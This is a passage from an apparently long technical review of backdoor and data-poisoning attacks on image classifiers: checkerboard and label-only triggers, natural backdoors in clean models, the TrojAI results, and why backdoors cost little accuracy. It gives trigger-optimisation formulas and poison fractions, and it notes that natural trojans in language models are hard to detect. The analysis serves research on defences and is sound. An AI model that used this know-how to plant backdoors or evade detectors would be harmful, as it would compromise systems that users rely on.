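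$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

Because of the inverse matrix, a change of a given size produces more separation in directions where natural images vary less. Suppose images have a variance of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. Shifting them by 2 units gives a separation of $4/(2 \times 100) = 0.02$ in the first direction and $4/(2 \times 1) = 2$ in the second. Yang and colleagues assume that neighbouring pixels tend to be alike and prove that, under their simplified model, the best pattern is a checkerboard of alternating lighter and darker pixels.

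The attackers added the trigger faintly to 20 CIFAR-10 training pictures, 0.04% of the set. The attack succeeded 95.7% of the time, and clean accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 94.1% without poisoning. An unpoisoned network gave the target label to 5.2% of triggered pictures on CIFAR-10 and to at most 0.1% on three other data sets, so the response comes almost entirely from the poisoning.

This attack therefore does not need class-predictive features, and the results for different targets are stronger evidence of this. The researchers used the same pattern with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, and it succeeded between 90.4% and 96.8% of the time. No feature can predict all ten classes, because the probabilities $P(y = t \mid \varphi(x) = 1)$ and the base rates $P(y = t)$ each sum to one across the classes, so a feature that makes some classes more likely must make others less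 likely. So for at least one target, the attack worked with a trigger that did not predict the class.

That doesn't mean any pattern will do. With 20 poisoned pictures and the same limit on pixel changes, Yang and colleagues compared eight patterns.

| Pattern | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.6% |
| Random black-and-white dots | 4.2% |
| Computed from the training images, any colours | 10.2% |
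| Checkerboard of 2 × 2 blocks | 33.9% |
| Horizontal stripes | 58.4% |
| Vertical stripes | 84.0% |
| Computed from the training images, brightness only | 93.5% |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 95.7% |

The third row does not fit the theory well. Its pattern mostly failed, even though it was free to use any colours and so should separate the pictures at least as well as one restricted to brightness. The separation measure therefore captures only part of what makes a pattern easy to learn. The type of network also matters. Two transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, learned the checkerboard much less well from 20 pictures, with success rates of 35.8% and 50.2%.

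Yang and colleagues also reran Narcissus and got much lower success rates than the original paper. With 20 poisoned pictures and the same pixel limit as the checkerboard, it succeeded 0.5% of the time. With 500 poisoned pictures and what they describe as its published settings, it succeeded 50.1% of the time, about half the rate Zeng and colleagues report with 25. The first test used a weaker trigger and a different target class, which may explain some of the gap, but the second is harder to reconcile with the original result. How much an attacker gains by fitting a trigger to the class is therefore uncertain. This disagreement doesn't affect the checkerboard result.

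The checkerboard also weakens the argument that a trigger must resemble the features of its class to resist removal. After one repair method fine-tuned the network on clean pictures, the checkerboard attack still succeeded 94.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues then tried estimating the checkerboard component of every input and subtracting it before classification. Clean accuracy was 94.7% on CIFAR-10, no lower than before, and fell by 0.8 points on 100 ImageNet classes, so ignoring this pattern apparently has little effect on clean accuracy. The subtraction cut attack success to about 50% on both data sets, but doubling the trigger's strength brought it back to 89% and 85%.

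Both attacks are effective, but they are exceptions to the finding by Li and colleagues that networks learn triggers unusually fast. The loss on checkerboard examples was similar to or higher than the loss on clean ones. When Zeng and colleagues applied the isolation method to Narcissus with 25 poisoned pictures, none of the 500 examples it set aside was poisoned.

### How well do core features survive distortion?

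Zhu and colleagues measured the strength of the competing features more directly. They added adversarial noise to every training picture in 100 ImageNet classes, each with 500 training pictures. They computed the noise with a network trained to resist it, reasoning that such a network relies mostly on the features that define the classes. They then trained ordinary networks on the distorted pictures and tested them on clean ones.

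| Largest change per pixel, out of 255 | Clean accuracy, VGG-16 | Clean accuracy, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.0% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 84.7% | 78.1% |
| 8 | 83.9% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 80.8% | 70.4% |
| 16 | 76.7% | 64.8% |

The researchers conclude that the true features of a class are highly effective, because the networks still do well when those features are distorted. This would explain why networks learn them instead of faint triggers. But the networks may not have learned those features from the distorted pictures. The accuracies in the first row are identical to those that Zhu and colleagues report elsewhere for networks pretrained on the whole of ImageNet. If the distortion experiment used the same starting point, the networks had already learned a good deal about undistorted objects. Accuracy also fell by 9 to 15 points, which is substantial. The experiment is consistent with true features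 being hard to suppress, but it doesn't show how well a network could learn without them.

The paper's own attack used a trigger that people would recognise as part of the picture's content. The trigger was a tall purple hairstyle for faces and the look of an oil painting for ImageNet photographs. The attack altered 80% of the target class's images without changing any labels, and was tested on both networks.

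| Data and network | Attack success | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, VGG-16 | 78.2% | 79.7% | 80.2% |
| Faces, ResNet-18 | 80.6% | 77.2% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet classes, VGG-16 | 66.4% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| ImageNet classes, ResNet-18 | 59.3% | 82.5% | 79.8% |

Zhu and colleagues suggest that clean accuracy rose on ImageNet because the restyled pictures added useful variety to the training set. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they restyled only 0.8% of the training pictures, all from one of the 100 classes. Improving accuracy on that class could raise the average by at most one percentage point.

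A hairstyle is a natural feature, but it doesn't have to predict the target person before the attack. The researchers advise choosing an attribute value that rarely appears in the data, because the network would learn from other people with the same hair that it doesn't indicate the target. They also tested a trigger computed to push any picture towards the target class. It succeeded 46% to 56% of the time on faces and 16% to 19% on ImageNet, less often than the hairstyle or the painting style. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predictiveness, because the computed trigger was limited to very faint pixel changes, while the attribute triggers altered the picture much more.

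### Attacks that use only natural content

Some attackers don't need to edit the training pictures. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) describes an attacker who labels pictures for a company and can change only the labels. The attacker picks a property that some pictures already have and relabels those pictures as the target class. In the experiments, the property was a high weighted sum of the pixels in one corner, and the researchers relabelled the 5% of training pictures with the highest sums.

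On CIFAR-10, with "frog" as the target label, a ResNet-20 gave that label to 89.9% of the non-frog test pictures that naturally had the property. The rate was 48.2% for other pictures that the researchers edited slightly to give them the property. For a small transformer, the rates were 62.7% and 39.1%. The relabelled pictures originally came from a fairly even mix of classes, with trucks somewhat more common than the rest, so nothing suggests that the property indicated frogs before the false labels created that link.

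The paper shows clean accuracy only as curves and describes a slight drop as the poison fraction rises. Some loss is unavoidable because ordinary test pictures also contain this trigger. If 5% of them contain it and 90% of those aren't frogs, an 89.9% success rate means the network mislabels about 4% of the test set as frogs. It would have got a few of those wrong anyway, but clean accuracy could still fall by nearly 4 points.

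In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues used whole objects as triggers, choosing ones that appear alongside many classes. Jeans, for example, appear with guitars, motorcycles and umbrellas. Pictures containing the trigger and relabelled as the target class made up 20% of the training data. On Open Images, a large collection in which each photograph has labels for several objects, the backdoored networks gave the target label to 68% of pictures containing the trigger, compared with 0% for networks trained without a backdoor. An object that appears with many classes is a poor predictor of any one of them, so here, too, the relabelling created the association between trigger and target.

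Clean accuracy fell from 79% to 72%. Wenger and colleagues measured it on pictures without the trigger object, so the explanation for the corner-pixel attack doesn't apply. More likely, accuracy fell because the relabelled pictures still show guitars or motorcycles, and training on them with the wrong label makes those objects harder to learn. When the researchers didn't screen out classes that often appear together, clean accuracy was only 58%. These losses come from adding a backdoor and don't measure how much accuracy a model would lose by ignoring jeans.

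An attacker could still benefit from a correlation that already exists, for instance by using grass as the trigger for "cow". The experiments show that attacks can succeed without such a correlation, but not how much one would help, because none of them compares a target class that a natural trigger already predicts with one that it doesn't, at the same poison fraction.

### Suppressing one kind of feature

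Turner and colleagues made the trigger more useful by weakening the core features in a few pictures. Changing how the whole network trains can have a similar effect. Adversarial training, a common defence against small pixel changes, trains the network on correctly labelled pictures that have been altered to fool it. This discourages the network from relying on faint patterns that such changes can erase, including some that predict labels in clean data.

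In *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, Weng, Lee and Wu (2020) found that adversarially trained image classifiers resisted small changes to their inputs better but were more vulnerable to backdoors. A plausible explanation is that small pixel changes cannot erase a visible patch, so the patch remains a reliable cue for the target label, while adversarial training removes some competing cues.

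The finding depends on the kind of adversarial training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Gao, Wu and colleagues tested different types and sizes of image change and found that training against spatial changes, which move pixels instead of altering their values, notably protected against patch triggers. A defence can therefore help if it makes the patch itself less reliable, but it can make the attack easier if it suppresses only the features that compete with the patch. Similarly, removing one natural shortcut may increase a network's reliance on another.

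## Do models trained on clean data already contain backdoors?

An attacker may not need to poison an image classifier's training data. She can take a model trained on clean data, search for a change that pushes most images towards one label, and use that change, called a natural backdoor, as her trigger. If natural backdoors work because the model learned features that predict labels in clean data, they are strong evidence that triggers can exploit shortcuts. But a model can also respond to a pattern even if it doesn't help predict labels, so a working trigger isn't enough to show that the model learned a shortcut.

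### Searching downloaded models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 models from public collections: 40 image classifiers, 14 text models and two models that analyse computer code. They found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. The version published at a security conference in 2024, *Exploring Inherent Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues), reports the same 315 backdoors in 54 models, probably because it leaves out the two code models.

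Tao and colleagues' leading example is a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the image, for a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. When they pasted it onto all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, the network gave the attacker's label to 93.82% of them. The planted patch they show for comparison covers 4.6% of the image. They conclude that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones.

The search leaves the model alone and adjusts the trigger. For a patch, the altered picture is

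$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot\delta$$

where $\delta$ holds the trigger's colours and the mask $m$ has a number for each pixel, from 0 (keep the original) to 1 (replace it). An optimiser changes $m$ and $\delta$ in small steps to reduce the average, over a sample of clean pictures, of

$$L(f(x'), t) + \lambda k\left(\frac{d}{\beta}\right)^{b}$$

The loss $L$ is small when the model gives the target label $t$ to the altered picture. The rest of the expression penalizes $d$, the size of the change, and rises steeply around the limit $\beta$. With an exponent $b$ of 10, for example, the bracket raised to that power is about 0.001 at half the limit, 1 at the limit and 6 at 1.2 times the limit. The resulting trigger is just small enough to meet the limit and redirects as many of the sample pictures as possible.

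The measure of a trigger's size, $d$, depends on the kind of trigger. For a patch, it is the number of altered pixels. For a faint overlay, it is the largest change to any pixel. For a photo filter, it is a distance between the internal features that another network computes for the original and filtered pictures. Tao and colleagues took these categories from 20 planted attacks in the literature and accepted a natural trigger only if it was no larger than the corresponding planted one. They fitted most triggers on 300 ImageNet pictures or 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and measured attack success on the whole test set.

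The averages below cover 20 CIFAR-10 models. The researchers tried five or six target labels per model and counted the most successful.

| Change to the picture | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Half of another picture pasted in | 99.95% |
| Faint noise over the whole picture | 95.5% |
| Small patch | 88.3% |
| Faint stripes | 68.7% |
| Photo filter | 68.0% |
| Slight warping | 31.5% |

The first row is hardly a flaw in the model, because a picture that is half aeroplane does show part of an aeroplane. Tao and colleagues also call the result unsurprising. Warping mostly failed, which they attribute to such distortions not occurring in the real world. That would fit the idea that models pick up triggers from their data, but they didn't test it.

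The total of 315 also depends on how extensively the researchers searched. Three existing scanners found 24, 53 and 65 natural backdoors in the same models, all of them patches. When Tao and colleagues added a new category, patterns defined by their frequencies, they found a trigger resembling raindrops or water waves that redirected an average of 89.4% of pictures across 20 models. Searching more categories and target labels would presumably increase the total.

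How thoroughly one searches for a trigger helps to explain an apparent conflict with Sun and colleagues, whose substitute triggers worked on backdoored classifiers but not on clean ones. In one of their tests, the best of four substitute patches succeeded every time on each of eight poisoned models, while two clean models still labelled more than half of the patched pictures correctly. A clean model can classify pictures correctly despite a crude patch handmade from a blotch of colour, yet misclassify them when an optimiser has fitted the patch to that model pixel by pixel.

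### Triggers made of words

One of the text models classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and its trigger was the single word "tomatoes". Tao and colleagues report that adding the word flipped the model's answer on 90% of the test samples from two collections, IMDB (25,000 samples) and Rotten Tomatoes (1,066). In their example, inserting it makes the model call a warm review negative. The 90% presumably refers to positive reviews, since the model already calls the others negative.

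Perhaps "tomatoes" counts against a film because reviewers use the word when they mention the website Rotten Tomatoes, which labels badly reviewed films "rotten". If so, the word is a shortcut feature, like the grass behind the cows. To test this, one could count how often reviews containing "tomatoes" are negative and compare that with the rate for reviews in general. If the rate isn't higher, the model is reacting to the word for some other reason. The 90% success rate is compatible with either explanation.

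Another trigger, "compelling refreshing refreshing", made a model classify negative reviews as positive. These words almost certainly predict positive reviews, because critics use them to praise films. But praise is what makes a review positive, so the words are core features, like the fuzzy yellow ball in Khaddaj and colleagues' tennis-ball example. Three words of praise might also change a reader's mind about a one-sentence review. Tao and colleagues require that a trigger leave a person's judgement unchanged, but they enforce this by limiting the trigger's size, which for text means at most ten words. All 14 text models had a trigger within that limit that succeeded more than 80% of the time.

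### Do the triggers come from the data?

Tao and colleagues believe natural backdoors come mainly from the training data. They argue that a trigger that exploits a quirk of one network should fail on others, while a trigger that exploits something in the data should also work on other networks trained on the same data.

They tested this on eight CIFAR-10 models with different designs. Using 100 pictures, they fitted each trigger to three models at once, so that it wouldn't depend on the quirks of one, and then tried it on the other five. The triggers were a patch and a filter-like change, each in two versions: one meant to make the models label any picture "cat", and one meant to do so only for pictures of dogs. Most of the triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time on models they hadn't been fitted to. The filter-like trigger for all classes did worse, but even on the three models where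 it was weakest, it made them label about half the test set "cat". Random guessing would give that label 10% of the time.

This makes it unlikely that the triggers depend on the details of one network. But all eight models were trained on CIFAR-10, so the experiment can't show whether the triggers exploit something particular to that data set or something image classifiers have in common generally. A better test would also train the same networks on a second collection of photographs of the same ten classes. Triggers that exploit an accident of CIFAR-10 should lose most of their effect on the models trained on the second collection.

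Even if the dataset is responsible for a backdoor, the trigger need not predict labels, because a dataset can also leave a model vulnerable by lacking variation in some feature. Suppose that, after centring, every training picture has the value zero in some direction, meaning some weighted combination of pixels. Training a linear classifier by gradient descent never changes its weight in that direction, because the gradient there is always zero. If the weight started at 0.5, an attacker who shifts a picture by 10 units in that direction adds 5 to the score. The shift works as a trigger even though the feature never varies in clean data and so predicts nothing there. Other models trained on the same data would also get no information about this direction, but with independent random starting weights they wouldn't all respond to the trigger in the same way.

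Tao and colleagues provide some further evidence from a defence called STRIP, which overlays a suspect picture with many clean ones and checks how much the model's answers vary. A planted trigger tends to keep forcing the same label, so the answers barely vary. With natural patches, the defence let through at least 20% of the triggered pictures on 17 of 20 ImageNet models. The researchers explain that a natural trigger relies on features the model normally uses, so the features of the overlaid pictures can compete with it. This fits the idea that natural triggers are predictive features, but it would also fit any trigger that works only narrowly and loses its effect when the underlying picture changes. Hardening the models on such triggers weakened many of the triggers with a small loss of clean accuracy, but that doesn't settle what the triggers were either.

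### Natural Trojans in the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a multi-year programme called TrojAI in which teams competed to detect poisoned models and later to repair them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), lists "natural Trojans" among its main findings. Its summary says that models often develop vulnerabilities by learning incorrect shortcuts, and gives cows on grass as an example, but the report's experiments support a more limited claim.

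For each round of the competition, researchers in one analysis took each team's best detector and picked out the clean models that at least half of these detectors had wrongly called poisoned. Over the first twelve rounds, they found 126 such candidates among 1,730 clean models, or about 7%. The share ranged from 1% in round 11 to 14% in rounds 1 and 5. They then compared the candidates' training settings with those of 10,000 random groups of the same size to see whether the candidates had anything unusual in common.

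The candidates, which are clean models that caused false alarms, often had training settings in common. In several rounds, they had gone through stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. In round 5, half of the 36 candidates had learned from the same set of Amazon grocery reviews, out of 11 possible data sets. The report suggests that these reviews may create vulnerabilities, or may simply differ enough from the other data to confuse the detectors. But the patterns varied from round to round, and many models with the same settings caused no false alarms. Because the researchers tested each setting separately at a 95% threshold, about one unrelated setting in 20 would have passed by chance. Reese and colleagues are right to call these models "candidates", because a false alarm doesn't show that a trigger exists.

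The researchers looked for triggers directly in round 11, where the models classified traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. Their attack resembles that of Tao and colleagues, but was harder because the patch had to work after the same processing as the training pictures, including simulated rain and fog. They fitted patches of three sizes, either in the corner of the picture or on the sign, and repeated each attack five times from different random starting points. Small patches covering 5% to 15% of the sign most closely matched the triggers that the programme had planted in its poisoned models.

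Large patches worked on nearly all the models, clean or poisoned. A 48 × 48 pixel patch in the corner is big enough for the model to treat it as the main sign. Small corner patches of 16 × 16 pixels typically succeeded less than 20% of the time, although a few models were much more vulnerable. Small patches on the sign succeeded somewhat more often on average.

Some small patches on poisoned models succeeded more than 80% of the time. Where the programme had planted a trigger for the class under attack, 73% of these patches produced the same label as that trigger, and most of them looked like it, so the search had rediscovered the planted backdoor. When these rediscovered triggers were excluded, clean and poisoned models were about equally vulnerable.

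The researchers also replaced the fitted patches with plain black ones, random noise and traffic signs that the model had never learned. Black and noise patches had no effect at any size when placed in the corner of the picture. When placed on the sign, a black patch sometimes worked, presumably because it hid part of the sign, but small patches of noise or unfamiliar signs almost always had success rates below 10%. The fitted patches beat the substitutes throughout, so the model was responding to their content and not just to the presence of an object. The experiment doesn't show whether that content predicts a sign's class in clean pictures.

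Reese and colleagues conclude that natural vulnerabilities exist but are less severe than planted triggers, which the programme had built to work almost every time. Tao and colleagues think the two are equally dangerous. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but two differences would make natural triggers look stronger in the survey of downloaded models. Its triggers didn't have to work in rain and fog, and its table gives the best result over several target labels.

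### Satellite pictures

The last image experiment in the TrojAI report starts from known properties of the pictures instead of a search for patches. Reese and colleagues motivate it with a hypothetical classifier that labels satellite photographs. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases seldom do, so the classifier may learn that a pitch means "school". An army could then disguise a base by building a pitch on it.

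To look for weaknesses of this kind, they took a model that sorts satellite pictures into about 60 kinds of facility, with 67% accuracy, and asked whether its error rate within a class depended on where or when the satellite took the picture. Suppose that the model gets $m$ of $n$ pictures wrong in one group and $m'$ of $n'$ wrong in the other. With error rates $p = m/n$ and $p' = m'/n'$ and a combined error rate $p^*$, the score is

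$$S = \frac{p - p'}{\sqrt{p^*(1-p^*)\left(\frac{1}{n}+\frac{1}{n'}\right)}}$$

which measures how far the difference exceeds what chance would produce. For military facilities, pictures taken between 8:00 and 9:00 differed from the rest with a score of −14.3. For a band of longitudes that runs roughly from Ukraine and Egypt to the Urals and Iran, the score was −15.5, and the model made fewer errors inside the band than outside it.

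The researchers tried many time windows and longitude bands and kept the highest scores, which inflates them, but scores this large would remain significant after any reasonable correction. The size of the effects is harder to judge, because a modest difference can produce a large score when there are many pictures. If the error rate were 20% in one group and 40% in the other, the score would be −6.2 with 400 pictures in each group and −13.8 with 2,000 in each.

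A more basic problem is that the researchers never changed the time or place of a picture. They assume that the properties they test are independent of the class and of one another, so that comparing groups of pictures is equivalent to changing a property directly. But military bases near the Urals may look different from those in Texas and be easier for the model to recognise. The experiment also counts errors of any kind, whereas a backdoor sends inputs to a particular label. It shows when the model does unusually well or badly, but not whether the hour or the longitude predicts the label, or whether an attacker could use either as a trigger.

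The report also discusses natural Trojans in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It distinguishes them from Trojans that an adversary deliberately inserts, but treats both as ways to bring out harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour takes the place of an image classifier's target label, because a chatbot has no fixed list of labels. Reese and colleagues write that the number of possible text inputs makes traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for these models. A search that found no natural Trojan in a language model would therefore be poor evidence that none existed.

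### Starting from the labels

In *Statistical Adversaries*, Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026) searched the ImageNet pictures for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, then used statistical controls to discard links that could be due to chance. They tested the remaining patterns on trained models only after this step, and found that the patterns altered the models' predictions in a predictable way. Mandal and colleagues contrast this method with earlier attacks, which construct their patterns by optimising against the victim model or a stand-in for it.

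An optimiser that can query a model will return whatever changes the output, so its success doesn't explain why the model responds. A pattern selected from the data, before any model is involved, is already known to predict the label in clean pictures. The experiment can then test separately whether models depend on that pattern, and it could have found that they don't.

One way to get a pattern from data alone is to average all the pictures of one class and subtract the average of all the others. If pictures of sharks tend to be blue towards the edges, the difference will be a blue frame. Adding a faint version of that frame to a picture of a dog makes it more like the shark pictures in that one respect. This is the simplest possible version, for illustration, and a serious analysis would have to look for subtler patterns.

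The statistical controls are essential because ImageNet has so many classes that some patterns will seem linked to a class by chance. Comparing 100 patterns with 1,000 classes means testing 100,000 possible links. Even if none were real, a test with a 1% false positive rate would accept about 1,000 of them.

Mandal and colleagues report two further results. First, the patterns had more targeted effects than generic corruptions such as noise or blur. Any sufficiently severe damage to a picture changes a model's answers, but there is no reason to expect generic damage to favour the label that goes with the pattern in the data. Second, the effects carried over between different kinds of network. Tao and colleagues had fitted their triggers to three of the networks they tested, and those three might share quirks with the rest. Mandal and colleagues derived their patterns from the data without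 using any network, so when several networks respond to the same pattern, the simplest explanation is that they all learned its link to the label from their training pictures.

The effects may be weaker than those of a planted trigger. A summary of the paper on the document-sharing site DocShare describes the patterns as moving the target label into the model's top few answers, but not consistently into first place. The summary may not be the researchers' own wording, but if it is accurate, many of the patterns don't qualify as natural backdoors, which have to change the label the model gives. Selecting patterns by their link to a label also doesn't separate shortcuts, such as the blue water around sharks, from core features, such as the stripes on zebras.

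### Universal perturbations

A sceptic could accept all of Tao and colleagues' results and still deny that natural backdoors have anything to do with prediction. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that a single, almost invisible pattern can make a network misclassify most natural images. On the sceptic's view, the search for natural backdoors finds the same kind of pattern, but one that makes the network predict a chosen label.

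Tao and colleagues reply that a universal perturbation has no target label and must be nearly invisible, while natural backdoors include patches, filters and other visible changes. This is a fair distinction between how the two attacks may change an image, but it doesn't show that they succeed for different reasons. The transfer test doesn't separate them either, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that their perturbations also worked well across different networks. They attribute this to similarities in the geometry of the networks' boundaries between classes.

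The sceptic still has to show that universal perturbations don't predict labels. Researchers have argued about this since Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) published *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider tasks with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and let a feature $\varphi$ be a number computed from the picture. The feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has made the worst small change $\delta$ that the rules allow:

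$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\varphi(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

Suppose a faint texture has the value +0.1 in pictures of dogs and −0.1 in pictures of cats. The first average is 0.1, so the texture is useful. If an attacker can shift it by 0.3 without anyone noticing, the second average is −0.2, so the texture isn't robust. A network that uses the texture is more accurate on clean pictures but easier to fool.

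To test whether real networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues chose a new label for each CIFAR-10 training picture and made a tiny, computed change to the picture so that a trained network would give it that label. They then replaced the original label with the new one. To a person, almost every label in the new data set looks wrong, such as "frog" on a picture of a dog. The researchers trained a new network on this set alone and tested it on clean, correctly labelled pictures.

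With new labels chosen at random, the fresh network got 63.3% of the clean test pictures right, compared with 10% for guessing. A stricter version moved every class to the next label, so that all dogs became "frog" and all frogs became "horse". A network that learned from the visible animals would then get almost every clean picture wrong, but this one got 43.7% right. The tiny changes must therefore have contained features that also predict the labels of clean pictures.

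In the same year, Preetum Nakkiran replied with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He computed changes that fooled one network but not others, and repeated the relabelling experiment with them. The new networks learned nothing useful about clean pictures. The two results are compatible, because some changes that fool a network contain predictive features and others exploit faults of that network alone. Nakkiran's useless changes didn't transfer to other networks, so a trigger that works on five unfamiliar networks is at least less likely to exploit a fault peculiar to one.

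*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also challenges the word "features". It found that non-robust features were of little use in methods that learn from pictures without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image, while robust features and those of ordinary pictures remained useful. It concludes that non-robust features are more like shortcuts that suit one way of training. This is a good reason to doubt that they capture anything important about dogs or frogs, but they still have predictive value for a classifier.

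The changes in all three papers differ from picture to picture, whereas a natural backdoor applies one fixed rule. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) studied a closer case, in which the same perturbation is applied to every picture to target a particular label. It found that these perturbations contained much less information useful for classifying clean pictures than perturbations computed for each picture. The sceptic is therefore partly right. A fixed trigger can have some predictive value, but less than Ilyas and colleagues' result would suggest.

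### Prediction and exploitability

| Evidence | Predicts labels on clean data | Redirects an unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers found by searching 56 downloaded models | Not shown | Yes, often on most inputs |
| Fitted patches on traffic signs | Not shown | Yes, less reliably than planted triggers |
| Time and place of satellite pictures | Not shown | Not tested |
| Label-linked patterns from ImageNet | Yes | Predictions shift towards the linked label |
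| Tiny changes computed for each picture | Yes, for some of them | Yes, but with no fixed trigger |

Only the ImageNet patterns have a measured link to the label and also affect unpoisoned models when applied as a fixed change. The strongest natural triggers, such as the 0.9% patch, were found without checking for such a link. Researchers could check by measuring how strongly each clean image contains the patch's pattern and testing whether images with more of it belong to the target class more often.

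## Why can a model carry a backdoor without losing clean accuracy?

Searching for a natural backdoor doesn't change the model, so its clean accuracy stays the same. Planting a backdoor does change the model, and the attacker's rule could interfere with the ordinary task. The traffic-sign detectors in *BadNets* lost up to 2.9 points of clean accuracy, but each figure came from a single training run. Studies that trained more models usually found losses below one point.

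### How large is the loss?

In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained about 11,000 backdoored image classifiers and 60 clean ones. Most triggers were plain squares of different sizes, positions and colours, and two further attacks used subtler changes such as warping. They poisoned between 0.5% and 2% of the training set. The table shows the percentage-point change in average clean accuracy when 2% was poisoned.

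| Data set | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | −0.19 | −0.17 | −0.64 | +0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | −0.77 | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.25 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | −0.84 | −0.28 | −2.06 | −0.33 |

Accuracy fell in eleven of the twelve cases, and generally fell further as the poison fraction rose, so the small loss is probably real. But the averages combine attacks that worked with many that failed, so they don't show how much accuracy a model loses when the backdoor works.

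Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, tested an attack that can make a model assign a picture to any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, depending on which trigger the attacker adds. Their clean ResNet-18 classified 68.49% of the validation pictures correctly. The twelve networks trained on poisoned data, including those for simpler comparison attacks, scored between 68.51% and 69.78%. Half of these attacks failed, but the four that succeeded more than 90% of the time left clean accuracy at 68.9% or higher. They trained only one clean network, and it probably scored slightly below average for clean training, since there is no obvious reason for poisoned data to help. The comparison rules out a large loss in accuracy but could easily miss one of a few tenths of a percentage point.

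In *The Eminence in Shadow*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) report a more recent attack that needs much less poisoned data. It altered at most 0.01% of the training examples, or at most five pictures in a training set the size of CIFAR-10's. The attack succeeded at least 90% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by under 0.5%. They attribute the small loss to the poisoned examples lying in a sparse region between two classes in the network's internal representation. Few clean pictures fall there, so the boundary between the classes can move without changing many of the network's answers on clean data.

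### Room for a second rule

Whether a network can learn the attacker's rule without changing its answers on clean pictures depends on the model and the data.

Suppose a classifier uses two numbers to classify each picture. The first, $x_1$, runs from −5 to 5 and measures how dog-like the animal looks, and the second, $x_2$, measures the redness of one corner. The classifier answers "dog" when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > 0$. In clean pictures $x_2$ is always zero, so setting $w_1 = 1$ gives the correct rule, "dog if $x_1 > 0$", whatever the value of $w_2$. An attacker can therefore set $w_2 = 10$ without changing the answer on any clean picture. If the attacker's trigger sets $x_2 = 1$, a triggered picture scores at least $-5 + 10 = 5$, and the classifier always answers "dog".

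Now suppose that the corner's redness varies naturally, so that clean pictures fill an area of the plane on both sides of the boundary. Any other straight boundary would disagree with the correct one somewhere in that area and mislabel some clean pictures. Perfect clean accuracy therefore requires the correct boundary, which also determines the label of every picture outside the area. The attacker can still use a trigger that already fools the honest classifier, but she can't plant a new one without reducing clean accuracy.

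In general, a model can carry a backdoor without losing clean accuracy only if its model family contains a second rule that agrees with the correct one on all clean inputs and gives the target label to triggered inputs. One can measure the family's capacity for such rules by counting how many separate sets of unusual inputs it can label in every possible combination without changing its answers on clean data. The count is one in the first example, because the classifier can give either label to pictures with $x_2 = 1$, but the same weight then forces the opposite label on pictures with $x_2 = -1$. The count is zero in the second example.

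Manoj and Blum (2021) studied a model's capacity to memorise backdoor data, known as memorization capacity. According to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024), Manoj and Blum measured it with a quantity similar to the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models can label in every possible way. They showed that linear models with more weights than the task needs have more of this capacity and are more susceptible to attack.

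Deep networks have many weights, so they should usually have room to learn a backdoor alongside the clean task. Experiments by Abad and colleagues fit this explanation. They started from networks already trained on ImageNet and kept most layers frozen. When they trained only AlexNet's last layer, attacks succeeded almost 0% of the time, and the network began to learn the backdoor only when they unfroze more layers. VGG, which has the most neurons of the four networks they tested, was usually the easiest to attack. The researchers suspect that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, contributes to AlexNet's resistance as well as limited capacity.

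### A poisoned mixture

Spare capacity explains how a model can carry a backdoor without losing clean accuracy, but not how much poisoned data the backdoor needs or how strong its trigger must be. In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) answer those questions for a model simple enough to solve exactly. They were partly motivated by Souly and colleagues' (2025) finding that backdooring a language model takes a nearly constant number of poisoned documents, regardless of the size of the training set.

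The data form two equally common classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The source class is centred on $\mu$ and the target class on $-\mu$, and both have covariance $\Sigma$. The attacker takes a fraction $\pi$ of the source class, adds $\alpha v$ to each example, and relabels it as the target class. Here $v$ is the trigger's direction and $\alpha$ its strength. Since the source class is half the data, a $\pi$ of 1% means the attacker alters 0.5% of all examples.

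Three numbers describe the geometry:

$$S = \sqrt{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu}, \qquad T = \sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}{S\,T}$$

The signal strength $S$ measures how far apart the classes are relative to their spread, and $T$ measures the size of a unit trigger in the same way. The alignment $\rho$ runs from −1 to 1. It is negative if the trigger moves a source example towards the target class, positive if it moves it further away, and zero if it does neither.

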